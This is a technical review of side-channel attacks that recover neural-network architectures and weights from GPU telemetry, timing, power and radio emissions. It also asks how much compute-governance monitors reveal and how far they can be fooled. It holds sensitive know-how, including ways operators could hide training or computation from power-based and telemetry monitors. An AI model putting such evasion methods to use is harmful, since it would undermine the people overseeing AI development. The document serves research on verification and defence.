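*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews this early work before presenting a new attack. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari and others ran a spy program on the same GPU as the victim and watched how the victim's activity changed the counter readings. They also tracked GPU memory use through an ordinary software interface. They detected keystrokes, identified websites and worked out the number of neurons in a small benchmark network. The neuron count is only one hyperparameter of an architecture, but the attacks led NVIDIA to restrict the counters to administrators.

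Wei and others got around the restriction two years later in *Leaky DNN* (2020). Their attacker and victim rented separate virtual machines that shared one GPU. The attacker controlled the software on its own machine, so it could install an older driver from before the restriction. The GPU alternated between the two programs, and the victim's work during its turn affected the attacker's counters in the next. From these changes, Wei and others inferred hyperparameters of three networks during training: a simple fully connected network, the image-recognition network ZFNet, and VGG-16. Mohammadi and colleagues list layer dimensions among the details that Wei and others recovered.

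This result was stronger than the one that had prompted NVIDIA's fix because the attacker recovered properties of several layers from a victim that was training, not just answering queries. It also exposed a weakness in the fix, which depends on the driver and therefore on whoever controls the software.

### Signals that remain without the counters

Ordinary users who are blocked from reading GPU counters can still get coarser readings through NVML. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied these readings and found two ways to use them to learn about someone else's model.

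The A100 has a separate unit for decoding JPEG images, and NVML reports how busy it is. A program that trains an image classifier decodes a batch of images, runs the forward and backward passes, and then decodes the next batch. A network with more layers takes longer to process each batch, so the decoder is idle more of the time. Miao and colleagues saw decoder use fall as they moved from AlexNet to ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers. They could also see when each epoch ended, because the program then tested the network on fresh images. Testing needs no backward pass, so the network processed images faster and the decoder was busier.

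The attacker in this test does not have to run anything on the GPU. But the signal is only a rough guide to the architecture, since a faster chip or a different batch size would also change it. A language model trained on text would not use the decoder at all.

Miao and colleagues' other experiment tested language models under a stronger form of isolation, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU mode (MIG), which divides a server GPU into partitions, each with its own processing units, caches and memory. The partitions still share the PCIe link to the host. The victim ran a language model in one partition and kept some of its weights in the host's memory, as operators do when a model is too big for the GPU. The weights moved across the link when the model needed them. The attacker, in another partition, read the amount of PCIe traffic from NVML about 50 times a second.

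Miao and colleagues recorded each of 12 candidate models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a small version of T5, 60 times and trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier identified the right model 93.75% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

This was a closed-set test, in which the attacker only has to pick the right architecture from a known list. A laboratory's unreleased model would not be on that list, so the classifier would return the closest match on it. All 12 models are also very small by current standards, and a model that fits in GPU memory would not produce this traffic.

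Still, PCIe traffic is among the nine NVML signals that Rahman and Tajdari propose to collect for monitoring. If the host must send all the weights over PCIe for every forward pass, the traffic in one pass roughly equals the model's size. An observer who could tell where a pass began and ended could then estimate the number of weights without a list of candidates. Miao and colleagues did not test this.

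Reading the signal less often may not weaken the attack much either. In a separate test on web browsing, readings from the GPU's video decoder taken only five times a second were enough to identify which of 40 websites a user had opened in 89% of cases.

Kim and colleagues' attack times the victim's turns on a shared GPU, so it needs neither the counters nor NVML. When two programs share a GPU in the default mode, the chip runs them in turns of up to about 2 milliseconds. A program that has little to do gives up its turn early. The attacker's program does almost nothing except measure how long it waits for its next turn, which is how long the victim's turn lasted. Over thousands of turns, the waiting times form a pattern that depends on the victim's kernels.

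They tested this on 20 image-recognition networks while the victim was training them, using three consumer GPUs released between 2018 and 2022. The networks came from three families (VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet), so many of them differed only in the number of layers or filters. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with how many cases of each model it identifies, was 94.4%. It did almost as well when the victim trained on pictures the attacker had not used in preparation, so the pattern came from the network, not the data.

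Average accuracy fell to about 86% when other programs ran on the GPU, provided the same number ran during preparation and during the attack. It fell to 50% when the attacker had prepared with one background program and then faced three. That is still ten times better than guessing among 20 networks, but too unreliable for an attacker who can observe only once.

This was also a closed-set test. The recordings contain some information about structure, since VGG-13, which has two more layers than VGG-11, produced a visibly longer repeating pattern. Kim and colleagues did not try to calculate the number of layers from the pattern, so their result shows that architectures leave distinct traces, but not that an attacker can infer an unfamiliar architecture from its trace.

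### How far the research has come

The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues, which focuses on work from 2020 to 2025, lists successful attacks on CPUs, GPUs, reconfigurable chips and custom accelerators. An attacker does not always need to share a chip with the victim. *Spy in the GPU-box*, which the survey also describes, used one GPU to infer information about a model on another GPU in the same machine. This was possible because the two GPUs competed for cache space.

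The examples are still mostly convolutional networks, and Mohammadi and colleagues list transformers as future work. *Veiled Pathways* does cover transformers, but its attacker only distinguished between known ones. Nobody in this line of work has recovered the width and depth of a large, unknown language model from caches, bus traffic or shared-GPU measurements. Mohammadi and colleagues also warn that mixed number formats, compiler optimizations and changing input sizes add noise to the recordings, and all three are routine in large language models.

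The lack of a demonstration may be due more to researchers' limited access than to a weak leak. Academic researchers work with the machines they can afford, and most assume that the attacker shares hardware with the victim. A developer training a large model usually has exclusive use of the chips, which keeps out such attackers but doesn't protect against the company that runs the machines or a verifier with a legal right to readings.

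### What the vendor fixes stopped

NVIDIA's restriction stops ordinary users from reading the counters. Switching off shared memory prevents the cleaner of the two cache measurements in *Cache Telepathy*. MIG prevents the time-slice attack because programs in separate partitions no longer take turns on the same hardware. However, it did not stop Miao and colleagues from identifying language models over the shared link. They suggest giving each partition a fixed share of the link, which would probably slow the whole system because busy partitions could not use idle capacity.

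Each of these fixes removes an observer but leaves the leaking computation unchanged. Yan and colleagues considered changing the matrix library to stop it working in blocks, but called the idea unreasonable because performance would be very poor. When Kim and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA replied that such leaks are hard to eliminate entirely without a significant loss of speed. It advised customers with sensitive work to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU, using either MIG or confidential computing, which protects a job inside a hardware-isolated area.

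A verifier could get readings through the GPU's operator, so most defenses against untrusted programs on the same GPU would not stop it. NVIDIA restricts access to the counters, but administrators can still open them to others, and a law could require the operator to do so. MIG separates tenants from one another, but the host's administrator can collect readings from all the partitions. Confidential computing is the main exception because it is designed to shut out the machine's owner as well. A verifier would then need the protected area itself to release the readings.

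A verifier would also have better data than the attackers did. Wei and others saw the victim's kernels only through disturbances in their own program, and Kim and colleagues saw only how long the victim's turns lasted. A verifier with a profiling tool could read the counters for each of the developer's kernels directly, without noise from other tenants, and repeat the measurement throughout the training run. The verifier would also have to guess less than Hu and colleagues, who had to infer each kernel's layer from traffic alone, because a profiler normally reports the kernel's name, which can reveal the layer, as Anwar and colleagues found.

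Operators can forge the counters, so a rule that relied on them would expose the architectures of developers who reported honestly. A developer with something to hide could send false readings and conceal both that and its architecture.

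## Recovering architectures from power and electromagnetic signals

A power or electromagnetic reading covers the whole chip, whereas attacks through caches, buses or counters observe only one part of it. The reading contains no memory addresses or kernel names, so an observer has to infer the layers from the shape of the trace. Several groups have done this since 2021, in some cases for networks with more than a hundred layers. They worked with one chip at a time, usually a consumer chip.

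### Why current follows the computation

A chip computes by switching tiny wires between two voltages, and every switch moves some electric charge. *NNReArch* (2022) expresses the current at time *t* as

*I*(*t*) = ½ × *C* × *V* × *f* × *D*(*t*)

Here *C* is the capacitance of the active wires (the charge they hold per volt), *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency and *D*(*t*) is the rate at which the wires switch. When voltage and clock frequency are steady, the current rises and falls with *D*(*t*), which depends on the operation and the numbers it processes.

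Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable and found that it varied with the kind of operation and the size of the input, but not with the input's values. A large multiplication keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy, and the current drops sharply in the pause before the next kernel, which marks the boundary between operations. A larger batch occupies more of the chip and strengthens the signal until every core is busy. After that, it only makes each operation last longer.

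### Labelling the trace and sizing the layers

Reconstructing an unfamiliar network usually takes two steps. The first is to label each stretch of the trace with an operation, such as a convolution or an activation function (a simple function applied to each number a layer produces). On one accelerator that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, convolutions produce repeated peaks, while the common activation function ReLU produces sharp spikes. Counting layers by eye is harder on chips that do more work in parallel, so researchers train a neural network on recordings of known models to label the trace. The network labels each stretch using what comes before and after it, as Hu and colleagues' method did for bus traffic.

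The second step is to estimate each layer's hyperparameters from the length and height of its stretch. These estimates often contain small errors, but adjacent layers have to fit together because the output of one is the input of the next. Maia and colleagues used this rule to correct the estimates with an integer program, which searches for the best whole numbers that satisfy given constraints. The program minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the first estimates and the final values over all the layers, so that it changes the estimates as little as possible while making them consistent.

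For a convolutional layer with an input *s* pixels wide, the main constraint is usually

output width = ⌊(*s* + 2*p* − *k*) / *t*⌋ + 1

where *p* is the padding (blank pixels added at each edge), *k* is the filter width, *t* is the stride (how many pixels the filter moves at a time) and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the input is 224 pixels wide, the padding is 3 and the stride is 2, and the first estimate of the filter width is 6. Filter widths are normally odd, so the real value is probably 5 or 7. A width of 5 would give an output of 113 pixels and a width of 7 would give 112. If the next layer's input appears to be 112 pixels wide, the program chooses 7.

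The calculation needs a starting point, so Maia and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the size of the images sent to the network. The attacker does not need to know what the images show or what answer the network gives.

### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The sensor took 47,000 samples a second, about 1/200 the rate of Gargiulo and Kulp's coil.

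The main experiment used an NVIDIA Titan V. Maia and colleagues trained their labelling network on 500 architectures and tested it on 64 others, with up to 514 operations each. The method had to build each architecture from its parts rather than choose from a fixed set of candidates. It needed only one recording of one batch for each network.

The method labelled 96.8% of the samples correctly and recovered the exact sequence of operations in 40 of the 64 networks. Across all 64, the recovered sequences needed an average of 11.8 corrections (operations added, removed or relabelled) per 100 operations. Since 40 networks needed none, the other 24 must have averaged about 31 per 100. The accuracy per sample was higher than these error rates suggest because long-running convolutions supplied three quarters of the samples. The method often confused short operations, with an F1 score of only 50%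 for one rare type.

For convolutional layers, the estimates of filter width, stride, padding and image size were right 96 to 97% of the time. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) notes that Maia and colleagues gave no accuracy for the number of filters. This gap is serious because the number of filters is a convolutional layer's width, the counterpart of *d* in a transformer.

The attacker also needs a similar GPU to train a classifier on. When Maia and colleagues trained theirs on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer, it still labelled 94.5% of the samples correctly. On GPU types not used in training, accuracy ranged from 61 to 94% and was highest when the training set included a closely related GPU. They used the same software versions throughout.

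All these recordings were made during inference. Maia and colleagues expected that training might reveal more, because the forward pass repeats with every batch and an observer could combine many recordings of it. They did not test this, and an observer would first have to separate the forward pass from the backward pass.

### Radio signals through a wall

The magnetic field around a cable fades within centimetres, but GPU parts such as the memory clock and the voltage regulators also emit radio waves that travel for metres. Memory traffic changes the strength of these waves, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio signal.

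*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a 2026 conference paper by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, describes ModelSpy, a system that uses these waves. Its antenna and receiver fit in a backpack. The receiver took 8 million samples a second around 5 gigahertz, and software filtered out noise and then reduced the rate to 10,000 samples a second. The targets were five consumer GPUs from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series, each with 8 to 16 GB of memory.

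At the standard distance of one metre, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of time steps correctly and got 94.0% of the hyperparameters right. The recovered sequences needed 14 corrections per 100 operations on average, and about 20 for ResNet-101, a network with many shortcut connections. When Xiao and colleagues trained Maia and colleagues' method on the same radio recordings, its sequences needed 49 corrections per 100 operations.

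They tested the effect of distance and walls on one of the five GPUs, an RTX 3060 Ti:

- At five metres, ModelSpy labelled 86.7% of time steps correctly and got 81.7% of the hyperparameters right.
- At seven metres, labelling accuracy fell to 42.3%.
- A concrete wall had little effect, reducing hyperparameter accuracy from 88.4 to 85.7%.

Collecting radio recordings of thousands of networks would have taken a long time, so Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy mostly on memory traffic. They measured this traffic with NVIDIA's profiling tool while their own GPUs ran 2,300 architectures, then added radio recordings of only 260 more. The memory data raised labelling accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6%. An archive of memory readings from known models could therefore help someone interpret another kind of signal, such as radio emissions, from an unknown model.

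None of the 260 test architectures were in ModelSpy's training data, so this was not a closed-set test either. But their layer types and hyperparameter values were all in that data, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ModelSpy has difficulty with unconventional designs. This limits its value to a competitor, because a new type of layer may be the most interesting part of a rival's model.

ModelSpy also depends on knowing the victim's software and hardware. After training on networks run with the programming library PyTorch, it labelled only 66.9% of time steps correctly when the victim used TensorFlow instead. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%. Accuracy averaged 70.5% when the practice GPU and the victim's GPU came from different generations.

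Xiao and colleagues reconstructed variants of BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, and the results needed about 9 corrections per 100 operations. Recordings of newer language models such as Llama show a pattern, but the researchers did not report reconstructing any of these models. They left models spread over several GPUs to future work.

### Power readings from software

Some chips measure their own power and report it to software, so an observer doesn't need a probe or an antenna. Gao and colleagues used RAPL, Intel's interface for reporting processor energy use. Their main experiment used an Intel Xeon CPU rather than a GPU, and they read its energy use 1,000 times a second. The attacker's program ran on the same machine as the victim's but in a separate container, an environment meant to isolate programs from one another.

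The test set contained 1,152 architectures that were not among the 10,000 used for training but came from the same families. The recovered sequences of operations were 99.75% correct, and the average F1 score for hyperparameters was 99.6%.

Those hyperparameters included the number of filters, which Gao and colleagues inferred from the amount of arithmetic in each layer. A convolutional layer performs

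*C*in × *K*² × *C*out × *H* × *W* × *B*

multiplications, where *C*in is the number of filters in the previous layer, *C*out the number in this one, *K* the filter width, *H* and *W* the height and width of the output, and *B* the batch size. The arithmetic can be estimated from the layer's stretch of the trace. If everything else in the formula is known, only *C*out remains.

For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, an output of 56 by 56 pixels and a batch of 64 images needs 14.8 billion multiplications. An estimate of that count that was 15% too high would give 147 filters. Rounding corrects the error, as it does for transformer widths, because the nearest power of two to 147 is 128.

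Gao and colleagues also trained Maia and colleagues' labelling network on their own recordings, which had a lower sampling rate. With 500 training architectures, the sequences it recovered were 54% correct, compared with 96% for Gao and colleagues' method. Better analysis can therefore make up for some of the detail lost at a low sampling rate. However, 1,000 samples a second may still be too few for a GPU, which finishes the same operations much sooner than a CPU.

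When Gao and colleagues recorded the processor's clock frequency instead of its power, the sequences were 99.04% correct. The method depended on the type of processor, and accuracy with power readings fell to 59.8% on another Intel processor. Recordings of 100 architectures from that processor were enough to bring it back to 97.6%.

*Energon* applies the idea to a data-centre GPU, the NVIDIA A40. It uses power and temperature readings taken seven times a second for two minutes. Both are among the nine NVML signals that Rahman and Tajdari propose to monitor. Unlike the reconstruction experiments, this was a closed-set test. The classifier was trained on 80 recordings of each model and tested on 20 more recordings of the same models.

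The first test used nine transformers built for the experiment. The classifier always identified the number of attention heads, and it told apart four 16-head models with 12, 24, 32 and 48 layers in 96% of cases.

Given eight public language models from four families, the classifier in *Energon* identified the right family 89% of the time on average. Four of the eight belong to one family, T5, so always answering "T5" would have been right about half the time. The classifier then distinguished the four T5 models without error, and *Energon* counts this as recovering the number of attention heads, because each of the four has a different number. But the T5 models with more heads are also larger overall, so the classifier may have told them apart by size. The result does not show that power readings reveal the number of heads in an unfamiliar model.

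Still, the readings were very coarse, and other work on the GPU did little to hide the model. With a large matrix multiplication running at the same time, the classifier identified the right family in about 89% of cases. Another favourable condition was that the GPU cooled to 28°C before each recording.

### Why weights are much harder to recover

A model's architecture determines how long each operation lasts and how much of the chip it occupies, and a single power or electromagnetic recording can show both. Individual weights are harder to recover because each one affects only a few bits among many simultaneous calculations. To find a weight's value, an attacker has to compare many recordings with predictions for every value it might have.

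In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered model weights from the electromagnetic emissions of tensor cores, the units that perform most of the matrix multiplication in modern GPUs. They held a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, and took 20 billion samples a second. By averaging 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network. They chose the inputs so that each result depended on only one unknown weight, which an attacker cannot do in the same way with a language model.

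The second experiment used a more powerful consumer GPU, an RTX 4090, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. An antenna took 4 million samples a second, first from 25 centimetres away from the chip and then from 100 centimetres away behind glass. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model generated. Larger batches lengthened each generation step, though not in proportion to batch size.

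Weights were far harder to recover at this distance. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings from 100 centimetres, the correct value ranked first for a weight in the query matrix, fifth for one in the key matrix and twelfth for one in the value matrix. The model has more than a billion weights, and the researchers say that exploiting this leak is not yet practical. Neither experiment tested architecture recovery, because the attacker knew the architecture in advance.

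Better equipment might not solve the problem. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an ideal attacker whose measurements contain no noise. Even this attacker needed 5,000 recordings to build a working approximation of an 8-layer network and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

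By comparison, the same kind of attack on AES, a standard encryption method, needs fewer than ten noise-free recordings. Qaiss and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. The numbers in a neural network's deeper layers vary less from one input to another, so each recording reveals less. Rounding also makes different candidate weights produce identical results. They say nobody has yet recovered all the layers of a realistic trained model this way.

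Users' data may be easier to recover than weights. Alhalawani and colleagues, whose Raspberry Pi recordings show the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, mainly wanted to recover the text the model was writing. In 97.2% of cases, they could tell which of 50 medical and other private words it had just generated. This was also a closed-set test with a probe at the processor, but it shows that a detailed trace can expose the data of a developer's customers as well as the model's architecture.

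### What it costs to hide the signal

The researchers propose several defences, but few of them measured the cost.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding operations the network does not need (Maia and colleagues) | Prevented correct recovery of the structure | Delay grows in proportion to the added work |
| Running another program on the GPU (Maia and colleagues) | Labelling accuracy fell below 50% at 45 to 50% background load | More power and possibly more wear; not measured |
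| Heavy background load on the CPU (Gao and colleagues) | Correctness of the sequence fell from 99.75 to 46.7% | Not measured |
| Radio interference, tested with a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre away (Xiao and colleagues) | Accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points | Deliberate jamming could disrupt Wi-Fi; not measured |
| Metal shielding (Horvath and colleagues) | Should stop attacks from a distance; not tested | Not measured |

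None of these studies gives the slowdown as a percentage, so they do not show how much speed a developer would lose for a given level of protection. Background work could slow the real job considerably, since a GPU that spends nearly half its capacity on a decoy has much less left for that job. Lighter background work uses less capacity but gives little protection. An ordinary web server running beside the victim's model reduced the correctness of Gao and colleagues' sequences only from 98.1 to 94.8%, and combining three recordings brought it back to 96.9%. An observer with access to a long job could combine many more recordings. Noise that hides the architecture may also hide information that a verifier needs.

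Maia and colleagues suggest processing very small batches, ideally one image at a time, so that the GPU never settles into a steady pattern. That may suit a camera, but a busy server relies on large batches to use its chips efficiently. Maia and colleagues also found that unusual software helps only until the attacker obtains recordings of it. Merging operations into fewer kernels has the same weakness. ModelSpy lost little accuracy after Xiao and colleagues added merged operations to its list of labels.

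When software supplies the readings, the simplest defence is to restrict access to them. Gao and colleagues reported the RAPL leak to Docker, whose container software they had used, and Docker prepared a fix. *Energon* proposes limiting the power and temperature sensors to administrators, or switching at random between versions of a model that behave alike but have different structures. It reports no measured overhead for either defence. When its researchers told NVIDIA about the leak, the company replied that telemetry should be disabled for security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG. A rule requiring power reports from those jobs would force developers to leave telemetry on.

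## What workload monitors read and how much it reveals about the model

Researchers who design monitors for oversight read many of the signals that attackers have used, but they usually want to know whether a chip is training a model, which is easier to determine than how many layers the model has. Most of the monitoring studies did not measure how much their readings reveal about an architecture, but their methods and data provide some evidence.

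### Nine signals, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 for data centres. They read nine NVML signals once a second, collecting about four million values. They then divided the recordings into 30-second windows and summarized each window in 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each window as training or not and was right 98.2% of the time.

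This judgment requires very little data and little knowledge of the hardware. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows, which hold only 45 readings, and a classifier trained on eight of the GPU models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth.

Rahman and Tajdari call these signals privacy-preserving, but they did not test what someone could infer from them, such as the model's name or size. The design of their classifier suggests that the readings contain such information. Its first stage uses the absolute levels of memory use and power to separate AI from other work. Its second stage separates training from inference without those levels, which Rahman and Tajdari removed partly to stop the classifier from overfitting to the specific models they had tested. Memory and power levels can cause that problem only if they help to distinguish one model from another.

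Memory use is the most obvious leak. A common training method keeps 16 bytes in memory for each weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the result of the backward pass) and twelve for the optimizer's records. A model with 6.4 billion weights then needs 103 GB, plus space for intermediate results. Other set-ups use fewer bytes. Gargiulo and Kulp retrained all the weights of a 21-billion-weight model on one H200, which has 141 GB of memory, so they kept at most 6.7 bytes per weight on the chip. A reading of 103 GB could therefore come from a model with 6.4 billion weights or one with about 15 billion. This estimate is rough, but it uses only one reading, and someone who knew the developer's usual software could narrow it.

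The first seconds of a job may be more revealing. Rahman and Tajdari's statistics include the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time until memory use levels off. A program that serves a model normally starts by copying the weights onto the chip. If this takes less than 30 seconds, the change in memory use is close to the model's size in bytes. If the serving software later reserves the remaining memory for its cache, only the earlier readings reveal the model's size. Software that reserves a large block of memory before loading the weights would hide the size from the start.

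The verifier may not need such levels to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference set-ups on an H100 and found that 101 of them did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. No fixed threshold for that ratio could separate training from inference, so the classifier relies on how the signals change over time. Even without the levels, the readings could still reveal information about the model, because timing also depends on it.

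### Three labels from ten million samples a second

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings on one H200, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights each and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training. Their classifier sorted workloads into training, inference and non-AI work, and they tested it only on models left out of its training data. It was correct 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

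They then repeated the test at lower sampling rates. At 1/256 of the original rate, about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still 94.6%. At twice that rate, it was slightly lower, 92.1%, so the figures vary by a few points for reasons other than the sampling rate. The small loss makes sense because frequencies above 20 kilohertz carried less than 1.5% of the signal's power in every phase of training and in inference. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz.

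A verifier who only wants to know the kind of job therefore gains little from sampling millions of times a second. But cutting the rate by a factor of 256, to 38,000 samples a second, would not protect the developer, because the recordings would still be about as detailed as those attackers have used to reconstruct architectures. Maia and colleagues used 47,000 samples a second, and Xiao and colleagues used 10,000.

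Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses 30 statistics computed from the recordings, not the recordings themselves. The statistics do not depend on the overall strength of the current, which removes one clue to the model's size. They include how often the pattern repeats and how the signal's power divides among 14 frequency bands, both of which depend partly on the model.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector and Gargiulo and Kulp's both caught most of the training workloads that the researchers had disguised, but they could miss many more when the disguise was new to them.

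### Size and depth in the training cycle

The optimizer update, the most recognizable sign of training, may also reveal how many weights the model has. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit this step. If it does, the update takes as long as the chip needs to read and rewrite the weights and optimizer state. Batch size does not affect this time, because the update happens once per training step, however many examples the step contains.

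With the 16-byte set-up, the chip moves about 28 bytes per weight during an update, reading 14 and writing 14. A model with 6.4 billion weights therefore moves about 180 GB, which takes about 38 milliseconds at the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. At 38,000 samples a second, the dip in power would span more than 1,400 samples. A model with half as many weights would produce a dip half as long.

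The length of the dip cannot distinguish a wide, shallow model from a narrow, deep one with the same number of weights, but the repeating layers might. Suppose each of the two 6.4-billion-weight models compared earlier (32 layers of width 4,096 and 128 layers of width 2,048) processes 4,096 tokens per step on a chip that performs 500 trillion operations a second. The forward pass takes about 105 milliseconds, and the backward pass takes twice as long.

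| Training on one chip | Wide model, 32 layers | Deep model, 128 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the optimizer update | 38 milliseconds | 38 milliseconds |
| Layers per second, forward pass | 305 | 1,220 |
| Layers per second, backward pass | 152 | 610 |

All these rates are far below 20 kilohertz, so a recording detailed enough for Gargiulo and Kulp's slowest test could in principle contain them. A filter that kept only frequencies below 200 hertz would remove most traces of the deep model's layers but keep the basic rhythm of the wide model's backward pass and the optimizer dip in both cases. No cut-off cleanly separates the frequencies that show the kind of job from those that depend on the architecture.

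These numbers are calculated rather than measured, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not try to count layers or estimate the number of weights. Several common practices would make the estimate inaccurate. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small fraction of the weights, which shortens the dip. Software can begin updating some weights while the backward pass is still running. When a model is divided among many chips, the estimate reflects each chip's share of the weights instead of the total.

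The length of a whole training step is a poorer guide than the dip. In one of Gargiulo and Kulp's set-ups, OLMo-2 13B and Qwen3-14B both took 1.24 seconds per step, although Qwen processed twice as many tokens. Someone who wrongly assumed equal batch sizes would still correctly infer that the models were similar in size.

### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

The monitor that Kimpson tested compares the live current with recordings of the operator's declared jobs (the reference) and looks for anything that does not resemble them, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

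In the test, one H200 ran a transformer with 168 million weights while a coil on its power cable took about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson summarized each five-second window in 25 statistics and scored it with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of examples at random values. An unusual example ends up alone after a few splits, so a window that resembles nothing in the reference gets a high score.

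Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. An alarm required scores above this threshold in three of five consecutive windows. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson had inserted into declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

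The monitor needs a detailed declaration. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the detector flagged every prefill window, even though the same model was running. With prefill included, it flagged one window in 170. One detector can cover several kinds of work, but the verifier has to record each of them.

An alarm, however, contains very little information. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work both scored between 0.66 and 0.71. An observer therefore cannot tell from the score whether an undeclared job was training or non-AI work, let alone which model it involved. The lowest score in the hidden training recording that most resembled declared work was only 0.017 above the upper end of the threshold's estimated range.

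The reference is much more sensitive than the alarms, though Kimpson does not discuss what it would disclose. Someone who obtained these labelled recordings could compare them with later readings to see when the developer ran each job and for how long. If every new model needed a new recording, the recording dates would also show when the developer was preparing to deploy one.

A reliable monitor also needs a larger reference. In one check, Kimpson used four minutes of decode from a single day as the reference, and the detector flagged 29% of decode recorded on other days. He therefore recommends recording over several sessions, with inspectors watching so that the operator cannot run anything else. An incomplete reference can also cause missed detections, which are worse than false alarms. When Kimpson left idling out of the main recordings but included it in those that set the threshold,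 the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of a fault. A careful verifier will therefore want complete recordings, which reveal more about the developer's work.

The verifier may not need to keep the raw current readings. The reference that worked in Kimpson's test covers 85 minutes, or about a billion samples, but the detector uses only 25 statistics from each window, 25,500 numbers in all. Kimpson used only one model, so it is unknown whether those numbers still identify a model.

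That gap matters for oversight as well as secrecy. Suppose a developer declares that a chip is serving one model and then serves a larger one. If the monitor can detect the switch, its statistics must differ between the two models and therefore reveal something about them. If it can't, the statistics may be safer to share, but the developer can run an undeclared model without raising an alarm. Checking a declaration that names a particular model therefore requires leaking some information about the model.

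### The amount of computing

Some rules depend on how much computing a developer uses. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how well a power meter could check such a total. They write the power at time *t* as

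*P*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) × *F*(*t*) + *P*₀(*t*)

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation uses and *P*₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only *P*. A job that performs half as many operations at twice the energy each draws the same power, and the operator controls much of what determines *r*, including the number format and the chip's voltage.

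Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as the ratio of the most hidden computation the meter cannot rule out to the most computation the machine could do in the declared number format. Measurements on A100 GPUs gave a worst-case ratio of 1.16. The ratio can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. In a more concrete test, a schedule designed to match the expected energy hid enough computation to give a ratio of at least 0.41.

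These results describe an operator who chooses the energy per operation to mislead, which an honest developer has no reason to do. In Wang and colleagues' measurements of ordinary inference, energy use rose almost exactly in line with the number of weights. Power readings can therefore give a fairly good estimate of the size of an honest developer's model, even though they place only a weak limit on a cheat.

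The check is much stronger when the developer provides more information. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the uncertainty to 0.059 in their most restricted case, in which the verifier could rerun the declared work under the operating conditions it had observed. Rerunning the work requires a working copy of the program or supervised access to one. A copy contains the architecture, so a verifier who has one does not need to infer the architecture from telemetry.

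The total alone reveals much less. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, 10²⁶ operations could train a model with 200 billion weights on 83 trillion tokens or one with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens. A competitor who learned only the total would know roughly what the training run cost but would have to guess the model's size.

### Checking a claimed size

Wave is the monitor that comes closest to reading out a model's architecture. Xu and colleagues presented it in March 2026 at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and systems. Wave checks whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. A customer paying for a large model could use the minimum to check that the cloud company is not serving a smaller one, and a regulator could use the maximum to enforce a size limit.

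While the model generates text, Wave reads performance counters for each kernel, including the bytes loaded for the query, key and value matrices. It then tests a claim about the model's architecture by searching for an architecture that fits the counts but contradicts the claim, and accepts the claim if it finds none.

Xu and colleagues published the code for their tests, which run versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on two consumer GPUs and an H100. To test claims about a model's minimum size, they use 75% and 125% of its real size. If the model has 8 billion weights, Wave should accept the claim that it has at least 6 billion and reject the claim that it has at least 10 billion.

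Wave's search is a form of architecture recovery. Yan and colleagues used cache measurements to narrow down the possible architectures. Wave does much the same with better data, then compares the remaining possibilities with a limit. The Wave paper's full title describes "privacy-preserving" oversight by means of "architecture observation", so the privacy it refers to cannot include the architecture.

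Hiding the counts and releasing only Wave's answer would give limited protection unless something also limited the number of questions, because a verifier who can test one claimed size can test others. About 31 steps of 25% separate 1 billion weights from 1 trillion, and five yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 32 possibilities. In practice, a check with 25% margins might leave the verifier unsure between neighbouring steps, but it would still give the approximate size.

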